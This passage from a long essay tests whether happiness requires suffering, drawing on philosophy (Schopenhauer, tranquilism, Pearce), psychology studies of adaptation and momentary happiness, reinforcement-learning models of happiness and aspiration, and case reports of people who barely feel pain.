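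The comparison doesn't help him much, because the man does feel something when he is alone. A general anaesthetic removes thirst as thoroughly as a glass of water does, but only the water is pleasant. If the difference is that the drinker is aware of his relief, as Schopenhauer thought, then that awareness itself feels good. Bather Woods accepts that such pleasures are real and argues only that they cannot compensate for pain. Schopenhauer was right that much of ordinary pleasure is relief, but he did not show that all of it is.

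### Tranquilism

A modern view similar to Schopenhauer's avoids most of these objections because it is a claim about value, not about what pleasure is. In *Tranquilism*, Gloor (2017) draws on Buddhism and Epicurus to argue that a moment of experience is as good as it can be for someone "if and only if she has no craving for change". A craving is a conscious need for one's present experience to be different, such as a smoker's longing for a cigarette or a walker's wish to be rid of the pressure in her shoe. On this view, stronger cravings are worse, and only cravings make an experience bad in itself.

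Gloor accepts that pleasures exist and that some are more intense than others, but he denies that the more intense ones are better in themselves than a calm state with no cravings. He thinks pleasure is useful because it drives cravings out of the mind, but meditation or absorption in a task can do this too. The person who wakes to music is a problem for Schopenhauer because her pleasure is real and needed no earlier pain. Gloor can accept both points, because in his view the pleasure made her no better off if she was sleeping peacefully.

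He also disagrees with Schopenhauer about desire. Someone planning a holiday may want it very much and feel wonderful. In Gloor's view she has no craving, because she doesn't need her present feelings to change. A desire for a degree may come from reflection on one's goals and involve no craving either. Schopenhauer concluded that life is not worth living, but tranquilism concerns only the value of experiences, so other things, such as achieving one's goals, may matter too.

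In Gloor's main example, a person lies half asleep in a comfortable bed at three in the morning. She can have two hours of the most intense pleasure of her life if she first walks through the cold for a minute, but she will forget all of it afterwards. Gloor thinks staying in bed would be perfectly acceptable. Many people would probably agree, but the cold walk, the interrupted night and the lost memory could explain why. The test would be fairer if the pleasure came to her in bed without any drawbacks. Tranquilism implies that she would still have no reason to prefer it for the experience alone, which is much harder to believe.

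Hedonists say we can know pleasure is good by experiencing it. Gloor quotes the philosopher Neil Sinhababu, who compares this to seeing that lemon yellow is bright. On this view, a person eating pizza can tell from the experience itself that it is better than merely being untroubled. Gloor replies that someone contentedly eating potatoes isn't comparing them with pizza and feels that nothing is missing. But this shows only that the potatoes are not bad for her. She may still be missing something better, like a person who has never heard music.

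Gloor also considers the objection that happiness has its own role in motivation, because a happy person wants her experience to continue just as a suffering person wants hers to stop. He answers that this isn't true of all happiness, since people who feel content after a sleeping pill rarely fight to stay awake. That seems right, but it leaves open whether the pleasures people do want to prolong are good in themselves. He accepts that neuroscience cannot settle the question and that people who value pleasure for its own sake are not making a mistake.

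Tranquilism puts the same upper limit on momentary wellbeing as Schopenhauer's view, but it allows for some kinds of sadness and pain. Gloor mentions patients with pain asymbolia, who feel pain but are not bothered by it, and concludes that such pain may not be bad for them. By the same reasoning, a tranquilist would have to say that a viewer who cries at a film and has no wish to feel any different could not be better off at that moment.

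## Whether we feel only changes: habituation and expectation

A man walking past a bakery may enjoy the smell of bread, while the people who live upstairs no longer notice it. Psychologists call this habituation, the fading of a feeling when its cause stays the same. The psychological version of the contrast thesis applies this idea to a whole life. Unlike Schopenhauer, its supporters can accept that pleasure is real and more than relief.

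1. We feel changes in our circumstances, not the circumstances themselves.
2. So a life that stays good will stop feeling good.
3. So we need bad times to go on feeling happy.

Even if we feel only changes, it doesn't follow that happiness requires sadness, because a life can change without ever being bad. But it would still matter a great deal if constant good fortune always stopped feeling good, and psychologists have been testing whether it does for about fifty years.

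The best-known theory of this kind is the "hedonic treadmill", which Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell described in 1971. They thought our emotions adjust to circumstances much as our noses adjust to smells. People react briefly to good and bad events and then return to a neutral state. They keep chasing the next goal because they wrongly believe it will make them permanently happier. If this is right, a healthy billionaire with many friends will be no happier in the long run than a sick beggar with none.

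### Lottery winners and accident victims

Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman (1978), in *Lottery winners and accident victims*, compared 22 winners of large lottery prizes with 22 people who had not won and 29 people paralysed in accidents. They expected two processes to limit the winners' happiness. Habituation would weaken the new pleasures money could buy, and contrast with the thrill of winning would make ordinary pleasures seem dull.

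On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.00 on average and the controls at 3.82, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The winners also took less pleasure than the controls in everyday things such as eating breakfast or talking with a friend. The accident victims rated their present happiness at 2.96.

The ratings in this study don't support the common claim that accident victims end up about as happy as lottery winners. Diener, Lucas and Scollon (2006), in *Beyond the Hedonic Treadmill*, calculated that the accident victims were about 0.75 standard deviations less happy than the controls, which most psychologists would consider a large difference. (A standard deviation measures how much people in a group typically differ from the average.) The victims were happier than outsiders might have guessed, but this may only show that outsiders are poor judges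 of how happy accident victims are.

The study also gives little support to the idea that suffering sharpens pleasure. If it did, the accident victims should have enjoyed small things more than the controls, and they did not. They compared their present lives with their lives before the accident, which they remembered as especially happy, and this did not make them happier. The winners seem to have enjoyed breakfast less because they compared it with something wonderful. So if comparison matters, having fewer extremely good experiences might help as much as having more bad ones.

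The groups were very small, with 22 people in each, so the researchers could easily have missed a moderate benefit from winning. They also had no ratings from before the wins and accidents, so they could not tell whether anyone's happiness had changed.

Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) used a much better design in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*. They surveyed more than 3,000 Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after a draw, and compared people who had won large prizes with similar players who had not. Since luck decided who won, the two groups should otherwise have been alike. The winners were more satisfied with their lives, with no sign of this fading after more than a decade. The effects on happiness and mental health were significantly smaller. Money therefore seems to lastingly affect how people judge their lives, but the treadmill theory may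 still be closer to the truth about how they feel from day to day.

### Baselines that move

Diener and colleagues accept that people adapt to many events, often quickly. But they argue that the level people return to is usually above neutral, differs from person to person, and can change.

Most people apparently feel better than neutral most of the time, whereas people with steady lives should feel neutral if we felt only changes. In an earlier review, about three quarters of the samples had more positive than negative affect on average. In the World Values Survey, which covers many countries, 80% of respondents said they were very or quite happy. Part of the difference between individuals is inborn. Among twins who grew up apart, identical twins are much more alike in wellbeing than fraternal twins.

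The best evidence that baselines can change comes from surveys that follow the same people for many years. In a German sample, researchers compared people's average happiness in the first and last five years of a 17-year period. About 24% had changed significantly, and 9% had changed by roughly two standard deviations or more, a very large shift.

In the same German survey, adaptation depended on the event. People who married became more satisfied with their lives for a short time, then on average returned to their earlier level. Widows and widowers recovered almost completely over about eight years. People who divorced or lost their jobs remained less satisfied, and those who had lost jobs seemed to remain so even after they found work again. In another study, people with the most severe disabilities were 1.20 standard deviations less satisfied than they had been before, with very little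 sign of recovery over an average of seven years.

Averages also obscure differences between people. Those who reacted most positively to getting married were often still more satisfied than their old baseline many years later, but others stayed less satisfied than before, and the two groups roughly cancelled out in the average. If adapting to marriage were as automatic as getting used to a smell, it should work in much the same way for everyone.

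Comparisons between countries also suggest that people don't adapt fully. A country's level of wealth strongly predicts its average wellbeing, while changes in wealth have inconsistent effects. If people adapted fully, wealth should affect wellbeing only while it was changing.

These findings rule out the claim that everyone always returns to neutral. They are less decisive about feelings, because many of them concern life satisfaction, and a person might still judge her life to be better after she has stopped feeling better. Diener and colleagues ask whether judgements of satisfaction adapt more slowly than moods. Even so, people adapted to marriage faster than to unemployment or disability, so the effects of some of the worst events lasted longest. This is a problem for the view that suffering is worthwhile because later experiences feel better by contrast.

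### Happiness during a gambling game

Yearly surveys are too infrequent to show how a feeling changes from one minute to the next. Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, studied this with a gambling game. They gave 26 people £20 each and had them make 150 choices while lying in a brain scanner. Each choice was between a guaranteed amount of money and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. After every two or three choices, the players moved a slider to show how happy they were at that moment, and the researchers converted its position to a score from 0 to 100.

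The players finished with £28.51 on average, but they were no happier for it. Their average rating was 60 at the start and 54 at the end, a difference small enough to be chance. The ratings still went up and down a great deal during the game, and the researchers explained the movements with this equation:

*Happiness(t) = w₀ + w₁ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ CRⱼ + w₂ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ EVⱼ + w₃ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ RPEⱼ*

Here *t* is the current trial, and each sum runs over all trials *j* up to and including *t*. The other symbols have these meanings.

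- *w₀* is the baseline, the person's level of happiness when nothing in the game is affecting it.
- *CRⱼ* is the certain reward, the amount the player received on trial *j* by choosing the sure option. It is zero if she gambled.
- *EVⱼ* is the expected value of the gamble she chose, which is the average of its two outcomes. It is zero if she took the sure option.
- *RPEⱼ* is the reward prediction error, the difference between what the gamble paid and its expected value. It is also zero if she took the sure option.
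- *γ* is the forgetting factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks the influence of an event with every trial that passes.
- *w₁*, *w₂* and *w₃* are weights for how strongly the person reacts to certain rewards, expected values and prediction errors.

Suppose a player has a weight of 0.4 for expected values and 0.8 for prediction errors. She chooses a gamble between £2 and nothing, which has an expected value of £1, and is disappointed to get nothing. Her prediction error is −1, so the trial changes her happiness by 0.4 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.4. If the gamble had instead been between nothing and a loss of £2, getting nothing would have been a relief and changed her happiness by 0.4 × (−1) + 0.8 × 1 = +0.4.

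All three weights were positive on average, and prediction errors had more weight than expected values. So high expectations make people happier while they wait and less happy when the result comes in, and the second effect is larger. The equation accounted for about 47% of the variation in a typical player's ratings. The average forgetting factor was 0.61, so £1 won five trials ago had about 8% of the effect of £1 won just now (0.61⁵ ≈ 0.08). Happiness did not grow with earnings because only the last few trials made much difference.

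Rutledge and colleagues ran further experiments to rule out other explanations. One was that players were reporting how well they thought they were doing, so 22 people played a version that showed their earnings throughout. The results were similar. In another version, 21 people learned the outcome of only about half their gambles. Choosing a gamble with good prospects made them happier even when they never found out whether they had won. A model using prediction errors explained slightly more of the variation in this group's ratings than one using the rewards themselves (a median of 43% against 39%).

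The researchers then put a shorter game on smartphones, with 30 choices and 12 ratings, and 18,420 unpaid people played it. When they divided the players into 92 groups of 200, all three weights were positive in every group, and prediction errors outweighed expected values in all but one. An independent team repeated the laboratory game with 50 people and mostly confirmed the original results (Vanhasbroeck, Devos and colleagues, 2021, *Testing a computational model of subjective well-being*). They had publicly registered their main analysis before collecting any data. There is therefore fairly strong evidence that expectations affect how people feel during games like this.

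In Rutledge and colleagues' equation, a guaranteed reward raises happiness even though it involves no prediction error once the player has chosen it. The equation therefore doesn't fully support their conclusion that momentary happiness reflects whether things are going better than expected, not how well they are going. If a player took a guaranteed £1 on every trial for hours, her happiness would settle at about *w₀ + 2.6w₁*, because with a forgetting factor of 0.61 the sum *1 + 0.61 + 0.61² + …* approaches about 2.6. Taken literally, the equation predicts that a steady reward keeps her happiness above its baseline.

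The researchers suggest that people in a changing environment would update their expectations and so adapt, as the treadmill theory implies. That is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. A guaranteed £1 may also have been a pleasant surprise, since players did not know what the next trial would offer.

### Learning or reward

In the gambling game, players knew the odds and had nothing to learn. *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward* (Blain and Rutledge, 2020) asked 75 people to bet on races between two cars. The screen showed the random number of points each car would earn them if it won, but players had to work out which car was more likely to win. In a stable version, the better car won 80% of the time. In a volatile version, the car more likely to win changed every 20 races.

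This made it possible to separate probability prediction errors from reward prediction errors. If a player thinks her car has an 80% chance of winning, her probability prediction error is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 after a win and 0 − 0.8 = −0.8 after a loss. She can use these errors to learn which car is better, and they are the same whether the prize is 10 points or 50. The reward prediction error depends on the size of the prize, which is unrelated to how good the cars are.

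Players took the size of the prize into account when they chose a car, but it mattered much less for how happy they felt. In the stable version, probability prediction errors explained 50% of the variation in happiness and reward prediction errors explained 38%. In the volatile version, the figures were 44% and 39%. Blain and Rutledge conclude that how people learn about the world may matter more for their feelings than the rewards they get.

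The paper's title is stronger than this evidence. Players were much happier after a win than after a loss (64 against 35 in the stable version), and winning is surely a kind of reward even if the number of points makes little difference. A simpler model that counted only recent wins and losses also did about as well as the best model with expectations, explaining 57% of the variation in the stable version and 63% in the volatile one, compared with 58% and 62%. A more careful comparison favoured the model with expectations in the stable version but did not clearly favour either model in the volatile one. Blain and Rutledge suggest that players can't have firm expectations when the odds keep changing. They also expect that happiness would depend on the size of rewards in a task where people needed to learn about reward size.

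If happiness depends on learning, the contrast thesis is somewhat weaker, because a player can learn that she was right about a car, or that it is better than she thought, without anything bad having happened to her.

### Happiness as a prediction error

Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, turned the idea that happiness depends on expectations into a definition. A reinforcement learning agent is a program that repeatedly chooses an action, receives an observation and a number called a reward, and learns to collect as much reward as it can over time. Daswani and Leike leave open whether such an agent feels anything. They identify its reward with pleasure and reserve "happiness" for something else, partly because adding a constant to every reward would not change which actions are best. Their definition is:

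*happiness = r + γV(next) − V(now)*

The reward that the agent has just received is *r*. *V(now)* is the agent's estimate, before it acted, of all the reward it would get from then on. *V(next)* is its estimate of all the reward that will follow this step, given what it has just observed. The discount factor *γ*, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. (Rutledge and colleagues use the same letter for their forgetting factor, which shrinks the influence of past events, not future ones.)

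An agent's happiness can therefore come from an unexpectedly good reward, which Daswani and Leike call "payout", or from "good news" about the future. In their example, Mary is relaxed about flying and is pleased when a flight attendant gives her a free drink. Then she hears that the engines have failed. The payout is positive, but the news is so bad that she is unhappy overall. If she had been certain all along that the plane would crash, the announcement would hardly have changed her expectations, and the free drink would have left her happy.

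The formula can give different answers for the same reward. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 at every step forever, and *γ* is 0.5. The true value of its future is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. The agent may not know this at first, so its happiness depends on its estimate.

| The agent's estimate of its future | Calculation | Happiness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 + 0.5 × 0 − 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 + 0.5 × 1 − 1 | 0.5 |
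| 2 (the true value) | 1 + 0.5 × 2 − 2 | 0 |

As the agent learns how good its future is, its happiness falls to zero, although its reward never changes. If it had started with too high an estimate, such as 3, its happiness would have been 1 + 1.5 − 3 = −0.5 for the same reward.

Daswani and Leike prove a general version of this result: if an agent knows its world, its expected happiness is zero. By definition, the true value of a situation is the average, over everything that might happen next, of *r* plus *γ* times the true value of the next situation. The estimates of an agent that knows its world are the true values, so *r + γV(next)* equals *V(now)* on average. Happiness is the difference between the two, so it averages zero. This holds in any environment and for any way of choosing actions.

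The agent's happiness need not be zero at every step. If a fair coin decides whether each reward is 0 or 2, the true value of the future is still 2, so the agent's happiness is 1 when it gets the reward of 2 and −1 when it gets 0. This looks very much like a proof of the contrast thesis, because an agent that knows its world can be happy only if it also risks being unhappy, and its happiness and unhappiness balance exactly on average.

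But the theorem does not cover agents that are still learning. The agent in the table starts with expectations that are too low. If it raises them gradually towards 2, it is happy at every step until it has learned the truth. It is never unhappy, so its happiness depends on ignorance rather than suffering.

Daswani and Leike point out that an agent could be happy at every step by always expecting the worst, but it would not choose sensible actions. In their example, an agent can stay where it is for no reward, or take a reward of −1 to move to a place where it receives 2 at every step. A pessimist never moves and has zero happiness, while an optimist is unhappy for one step and then happy until it has learned what to expect.

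The definition has little direct support from human data. Daswani and Leike tested it on ratings from the smartphone game, where its predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with players' reported happiness. The average was 0.60 for the equation of Rutledge and colleagues, and 0.59 for a model in which happiness is just a sum of rewards, with recent ones weighted more. Daswani and Leike call the result inconclusive. The average reward in the game was close to zero, so a reward and a better-than-expected reward were nearly the same.

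*Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) uses the same quantity to explain how people and machines might choose their goals. It proposes an agent that picks the goals from which it expects the most positive surprise. Once the agent has learned exactly how good a goal is, it expects no more surprise and moves on. This would explain why someone who has solved a maze doesn't want to keep walking to the exit. Gershman connects this to people's tendency to get used to good things. He also offers a version that combines surprise with ordinary value, because an agent with nothing left to learn may still prefer better outcomes to worse ones. The combined version seems more realistic, since people return to a favourite restaurant even when they know exactly what the food will taste like.

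### Expectation is not suffering

All of these models compare what happens with what the person expected, rather than happiness with suffering. For example, a woman's days might always have been excellent, at 9 on a scale where anything above 0 feels good. If she expects another 9 and has an 8, she will be disappointed, although an 8 is still very good and she has never suffered. If she then comes to expect an 8, the next 9 will be a pleasant surprise, so her life has all the contrast that the models require.

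The woman's slight disappointment over a very good day may be unpleasant, so she may not have escaped negative feelings altogether, but it is not bad enough to count as suffering. At most, it follows that happiness needs some mild letdowns, and even these are unnecessary while events keep turning out better than she expects. This can't go on for ever if she is good at forecasting, because she would learn to expect pleasant surprises and they would stop being surprising.

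Expectations can also come from what people are told rather than from experience. Rutledge and colleagues give the example of an airline that tells its passengers there is a 50% chance of a six-hour delay and later announces a one-hour delay. Their equation predicts that the average passenger will end up happier than if there had been no bad news at all. This resembles Leknes's experiment, in which people welcomed a moderate pain because it came in place of a worse one. However, low expectations make people less happy while they wait.

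### Whether prediction error is happiness or only moves it

The two models disagree about whether the woman is unhappy on her disappointing day of 8. By Daswani and Leike's definition she is, because her prediction error is negative. In the equation of Rutledge and colleagues, the same error lowers her happiness from a baseline, so she may still be very happy if that baseline is high.

In the equation, a person with no recent events of any kind feels the baseline, *w₀*, which can be anywhere on the scale. If happiness were only prediction error, a person with no recent surprises should feel neutral. Researchers who use the equation treat the baseline as important in its own right. *Language sentiment predicts changes in depressive symptoms*, for example, takes it to represent a person's happiness set point. Blain and Rutledge found that people with more symptoms of depression had lower baselines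 in the volatile version of the car game, though not in the stable one.

The equation doesn't explain where the baseline comes from. A good fit can explain why someone is happier at three o'clock than at two, but not why she usually rates herself at 60 when her neighbour gives a 40. *The social contingency of momentary subjective well-being* first puts each person's ratings on a common scale around that person's own average. This removes the baseline from the equation, which then describes only the ups and downs around that average.

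A defender of the prediction-error view could reply that the baseline is made up of older comparisons, which a game lasting less than an hour can't reveal. Daswani and Leike admit that their definition does not explain why people have different baselines. They suggest that the cause may be biological, or that people in different environments learn to call different levels "feeling happy". If the second suggestion is right, we can't learn much from a rating of 60 about how good someone feels compared with other people.

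The evidence on disability and unemployment is hard to reconcile with this reply. People who have been disabled for seven years have had plenty of time to learn what to expect, yet they remain much less satisfied than they were before. This is not conclusive, because they may be judging their lives rather than reporting their moods. Chronic pain is a clearer case, since someone whose back has hurt every morning for ten years expects the pain and still feels it.

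Daswani and Leike can accept this, because they distinguish happiness from pleasure. An agent that receives a reward of −1 at every step, and knows that it always will, has zero happiness by their definition. But if reward is pleasure, the agent is in constant displeasure, and a hedonist would care about that more than about its happiness. Likewise, the agent that always receives a reward of 1 has no happiness by their definition once it knows its future, but it has pleasure at every step and never suffers.

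## Whether sadness and pain do work that happiness cannot

The instrumental version of the contrast thesis rests on the worry that a person without sadness or pain might come to harm. If her days ranged only from good to very good, she would have all the contrast that happiness seems to need, but nothing would make her pull her hand from a hot stove or reconsider a bad decision.

1. Negative feelings do useful work. Pain warns us of injury, disappointment teaches us which choices to avoid, sadness slows us down, and grief and guilt tie us to other people.
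2. Nothing pleasant could do that work as well.
3. So people who got rid of negative feelings would end up less happy.

Most of the evidence concerns the first premise. The second needs separate support, because a house can need a way to detect fire without needing an alarm that hurts people's ears.

### Pain as a warning

The best evidence that pain is useful comes from people born unable to feel it. *An SCN9A channelopathy causes congenital inability to experience pain* (Cox et al., 2006) describes six such people from three families in northern Pakistan. All six had bitten and injured their lips or tongue in early childhood, and two had lost the front third of the tongue. The researchers first heard of the condition through a boy who put knives through his arms and walked on burning coals as street theatre. He died in his early teens after jumping off a roof.

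Six people is a tiny sample, but such injuries are so rare in other children that chance is not a plausible explanation. The six could feel touch, warmth and pressure, so a child biting his tongue had plenty of information about what he was doing but lacked a strong motive to stop. Any replacement for pain would therefore have to motivate people as well as inform them.

Not every pain is useful. A burn keeps hurting long after the hand has left the stove, and someone who has had back pain for ten years learns nothing from another morning of it.

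### Sadness and careful judgement

The case for sadness is weaker than the case for pain. Joseph Forgas, a psychologist in Sydney, has argued that mild sadness makes people pay closer attention to what they see and hear. For *On being happy and gullible* (2008), Forgas and East put people in a happy, neutral or sad mood and showed them recordings of people denying a theft, some truthfully. Sad viewers were more sceptical and better at detecting the lies. In a later field study, Forgas and his colleagues found that customers leaving a shop remembered more of the small objects near the till on gloomy days than on sunny ones.

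Both results have other possible explanations. People who become more suspicious of everybody will catch more liars, even if they judge no more carefully. The shoppers weren't randomly assigned to different weather, and rain may change who goes shopping and how long they stay. When the Open Science Collaboration (2015) repeated 100 published psychology experiments, only 36% of the repeats gave a statistically significant result. That figure isn't specific to Forgas's work, but effects of brief moods on judgement need large, independent repeats before anyone relies on them. Even if the effects are real, they come from a few minutes of low mood, which is hardly suffering. Warning people that some of the speakers are lying might help them catch liars just as well.

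There is even less evidence that sadness binds us to others. In *Two Sides of Emotion*, An, Ji and colleagues (2017) cite an experiment in which people primed with happy emotions behaved more selfishly than people primed with sad ones. They also asked 458 students in four countries to rate how positive and how negative six emotions were, from 0 to 6. The average positivity rating for sadness was above zero, but nobody could give a rating below zero, so a few students who saw some good in sadness would have been enough to raise the average above it.

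If negative feelings are useful, the happiest people might do worse than people who are slightly less happy. *The optimum level of well-being* (Oishi, Diener and Lucas, 2007) found this for some kinds of success. In large surveys, people just below the top of the happiness scale did best in income and education. The very happiest did best in close relationships and volunteering, which doesn't fit well with the view that sadness connects us to others. People just below the top are still very happy, so if mild discontent makes people work harder, it may be the feeling that things are good but could be better. Another possible explanation for the income result is that people who care less about money are both happier and poorer.

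### Agents that are never satisfied

Researchers can't randomly assign people to a lifetime of discontent, but they can run similar experiments with simulated agents. In *The pursuit of happiness*, Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022) used reinforcement learning agents to study why people so often compare what they have with something better.

In the simplest version, an agent moved around a 7 by 7 grid with walls inside. One square held food and gave a reward of 1 for every step the agent spent there. Two squares held poison and gave −1. All the others gave 0, including two "sinkholes" that were very hard to leave. The agent started in the corner opposite the food, had 2,500 steps, and could stay at the food once it got there.

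Dubey and colleagues judged each agent by the food reward it collected, minus any poison. But the agent learned from a different number:

*f = w₁r + w₂(r − Q) + w₃(r − ρ)*

The ordinary reward is *r*. *Q* is the agent's current estimate of the reward that will follow from the action it just took, with later rewards counting for less. The aspiration level, *ρ*, is a standard that the researchers set. The three weights, between 0 and 1, determine how much the agent learns from the reward itself, from comparing it with expectations, and from comparing it with the aspiration level. The researchers tried 1,330 combinations of weights, with a range of aspiration levels, in 100 variants of the grid.

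They then made the task harder. In one version, the agent landed on a random square every time it reached the food, so it had to keep finding its way back. In another, the food moved every 1,250 steps. The table gives the average total reward for the best agent of each kind.

| What the agent learned from | Food stays put (2,500 steps) | Agent moved after each visit (12,500 steps) | Food moves (5,000 steps) |
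|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 1,322 | 383 | 840 |
| Comparison with expectations only | 1,447 | 385 | 1,483 |
| Comparison with an aspiration level only | 2,097 | 772 | 2,669 |

A row of four squares with food in the last one shows why aspirations helped. The agent's estimate for every square starts at zero. With an aspiration level of 0.95, an empty first square gives it 0 − 0.95 = −0.95, so its estimate for that square falls below zero. The untried second square is still at zero, so it now looks better. The same thing happens there, and the agent soon reaches the food. An agent that learns only from reward gets 0 in an empty square, as it expected, so it has no reason to prefer new squares to old ones and wanders at random.

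Aspirations also helped agents leave a square that no longer had food. An agent that learns only from reward comes to value the food square at about 100, because it expects a reward of 1 at every step and the discount factor is 0.99 (1 ÷ 0.01 = 100). When the food moves, that estimate takes a long time to fall, so the agent stays in the empty square. With an aspiration level of 0.95, the estimate reaches only about 5 and falls much faster.

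Dubey and colleagues treat *f* as the agent's happiness, a definition they admit is very simple. By this definition, the agents that collected the most reward tended to be moderately unhappy. Their figures for the simplest grid imply that the best aspiring agent had a total happiness of 0.4 × (2,097 − 0.9 × 2,500), or about −61. The best agent that learned only from reward had 0.3 × 1,322, or about 397, although it found much less food. But in the second task, the same calculation gives the aspiring agent a total of about +73, because its best aspiration level was only 0.05.

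Aspirations could also do harm. In a larger 13 by 13 grid, some agents began to avoid the food because reaching it sent them back to squares they had come to rate very badly. In a different task, with ten gambles that all paid nearly the same, agents with aspirations earned no more than the others and were less happy.

The gambling tasks also produced a result that counts against the second premise. When the ten gambles differed more, agents that learned only from reward earned 4,384 on average, and agents with gradually rising aspirations earned 4,796. A standard algorithm that adds a bonus to rarely tried options did best, with 4,876. The bonus makes it explore without any dissatisfaction with familiar options. When the payoffs changed suddenly halfway through, however, the agents with rising aspirations did better than this algorithm, which was not designed for changing conditions.

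### Gradients of bliss

David Pearce, who wants to abolish suffering, accepts that feelings guide behaviour. Against the instrumental version, he argues that differences between good feelings could guide us just as well as the difference between good and bad ones. A person whose feelings ranged from pleasant to ecstatic would still have a reason to move away from what is merely pleasant.

Reinforcement learning offers some support for this. Suppose an agent must choose between two jobs that go on forever, one giving a reward of −3 at every step and the other −1. With a discount factor of 0.9, a steady reward is worth ten times its size, so the jobs are worth −30 and −10. If 5 is added to every reward, the jobs give 2 and 4 at every step and are worth 20 and 40. The second job is still better by 20, but both are now pleasant.

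Sun, Han and colleagues (2022) state in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* that, in general, adding a constant *b* to every reward adds *b + γb + γ²b + …*, or *b/(1 − γ)*, to the value of every action. Since every action gains the same amount, the best one remains the best. Daswani and Leike relied on this fact when they distinguished an agent's happiness from its reward.

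The result holds for tasks that never end, but it can fail when an agent can bring a task to an end. Consider a maze in which every step gives a reward of −1 and later rewards count in full. An agent that leaves in 5 steps gets −5 and one that takes 50 steps gets −50, so the faster route is better. If we add 2 to every reward, each step gives +1, and the 50-step route earns 50 while the 5-step route earns only 5. *RL Solutions Chap3*, a set of answers to textbook exercises, also concludes that such an agent would prefer to stay in the maze. Lowering every reward instead encourages agents to finish as fast as possible, as Machado, Srinivasan and Bowling (2014) point out in *Domain-Independent Optimistic Initialization for Reinforcement Learning*.

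Machado and colleagues remove the incentive to stop early by adding a final reward equal to what the agent would have received if the lowered rewards had continued for the remaining time. A similar reward would compensate an agent for leaving a pleasant maze. Pearce's proposal would therefore need more care than adding the same amount of pleasure to everything. Someone who enjoys sitting in a waiting room may not bother to see the doctor unless seeing the doctor is enough of an improvement.

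Human lives also end, so making every moment happier would change some choices about risk. A person with more to lose by dying would have a stronger reason not to climb without a rope. That seems to support Pearce's view, if one function of pain is to keep people alive.

A more serious difficulty is that people may not be able to feel unlimited pleasure. Suppose someone's feelings range from −10 to +10 and she can only tell them apart if they differ by at least 1, so she has 21 distinguishable levels. If we remove everything below zero without raising the ceiling, she has 11, and she will no longer feel some differences that used to guide her. Dubey and colleagues cite an economic model in which limits like these lead evolution to favour feelings that depend on comparisons. To preserve those differences, Pearce needs either a higher ceiling or finer discrimination. Whether nervous systems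 can provide them is a question for biology, since the mathematics shows only that negative numbers are unnecessary.

### Disappointment without displeasure

The constant-shift result concerns the best policy, which is how an agent should act once it has learned all it needs to know. Dubey's agents did well because of how they learned, and adding a constant to every reward can change how an agent learns. In a grid maze where only the goal gave a reward, Sun and colleagues found that lowering all the rewards greatly sped up learning. They explain that if an agent's estimates start near zero, lowering the rewards has the same effect as making the agent too optimistic at the start. Every place it visits turns out worse than expected, so it keeps trying others.

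If that is the whole explanation, Dubey's effect needs rewards below the agent's starting estimates but not below zero. This can be checked against the rule by which the agents learn. After each action, an agent changes its estimate in proportion to the error

*f + γQ(next) − Q(now)*,

where *Q(next)* is its estimate for the best action available next. Take the best aspiring agent in the simplest grid, with a weight of 0.4 and an aspiration level of 0.9. Its *f* is 0.04 at the food, −0.36 on an ordinary square and −0.76 at the poison. Add 1 to each, which gives 1.04, 0.64 and 0.24, and raise all its starting estimates from 0 to 100. The error changes by 1 + 0.99 × 100 − 100 = 0, so the agent learns and acts exactly as before. It collects the same 2,097 on average, but its total happiness on Dubey's definition rises from about −61 to about 2,439, and it never has a single negative moment.

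Dubey and colleagues compared aspirations with optimistic starting estimates and concluded that aspirations cannot be reduced to them. This is clearly right for aspirations that change during an agent's life, since starting estimates are set only once. But under their learning rule, a fixed aspiration level seems to be equivalent to starting estimates raised by exactly the right amount. That amount depends on the discount factor and can be very large, so an agent with only mildly optimistic estimates would behave differently.

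The agent with only positive rewards still has something like disappointment. On its first ordinary square it receives a reward of 0.64, which is pleasant on this definition, but it expected much more, so its error is −0.36. The original agent has the same error on that square. Since Daswani and Leike define happiness as this error, they would call both agents equally unhappy, whereas a hedonist who identifies pleasure with reward would consider the agent with only positive rewards much better off. The simulations therefore give some reason to think that learning involves disappointment, but they fall far short of showing that it involves suffering.

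High expectations also have drawbacks. Machado and colleagues tested optimistic starting estimates in two Atari games. The optimistic program learned faster in *Freeway*, where a chicken has to cross a busy road. But it was more reckless in *Private Eye*, where it had to avoid enemies, and took much longer to learn that some situations were bad. An animal that explored like this might not survive its first few mistakes, which is perhaps why pain is so hard to ignore.

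### A woman who hardly feels pain

People with an unusual mutation give some idea of what life is like with much less pain and anxiety. Habib, Okorokov and colleagues (2019), in *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient*, describe a Scottish woman who came to doctors' attention at 66, when she needed nothing stronger than paracetamol after a hand operation that is normally very painful. After a hip replacement a year earlier, she had rated her pain as 0 out of 10, except for a single 1 on the first evening.

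The woman is missing a stretch of DNA next to the gene *FAAH*, in a region called *FAAH-OUT*. She also has a common variant that makes *FAAH* less active. The gene produces an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a substance that acts on the same receptors as cannabis. Her blood contained about 70% more anandamide than that of four people used for comparison.

She seems happy. Her doctors found her talkative and optimistic, and she scored zero on standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression. She said she never panicked, even in a recent car accident. Scotch bonnet chillies gave her only a "pleasant glow" in the mouth. Her case suggests that happiness does not require regular pain or fear.

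But her inability to feel pain had led to injuries. She had often burned herself without noticing until she smelled her own flesh, and she had scars on her arms and the backs of her hands. She had also broken a wrist without pain, and her hip had badly deteriorated before the operation without hurting. She reported frequent memory lapses too, such as losing words mid-sentence, though the mutation may cause these separately from her lack of pain.

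Her case supports the first premise of the instrumental argument, since she would have noticed the burns sooner if she had felt pain. It provides little evidence about the second premise, because she had only smell and sight to warn her, whereas Pearce proposes to replace pain with another feeling that would make people pull their hands away. Despite her injuries, she reached her sixties in good general health. Habib and colleagues report that her wounds healed quickly, which may have helped.

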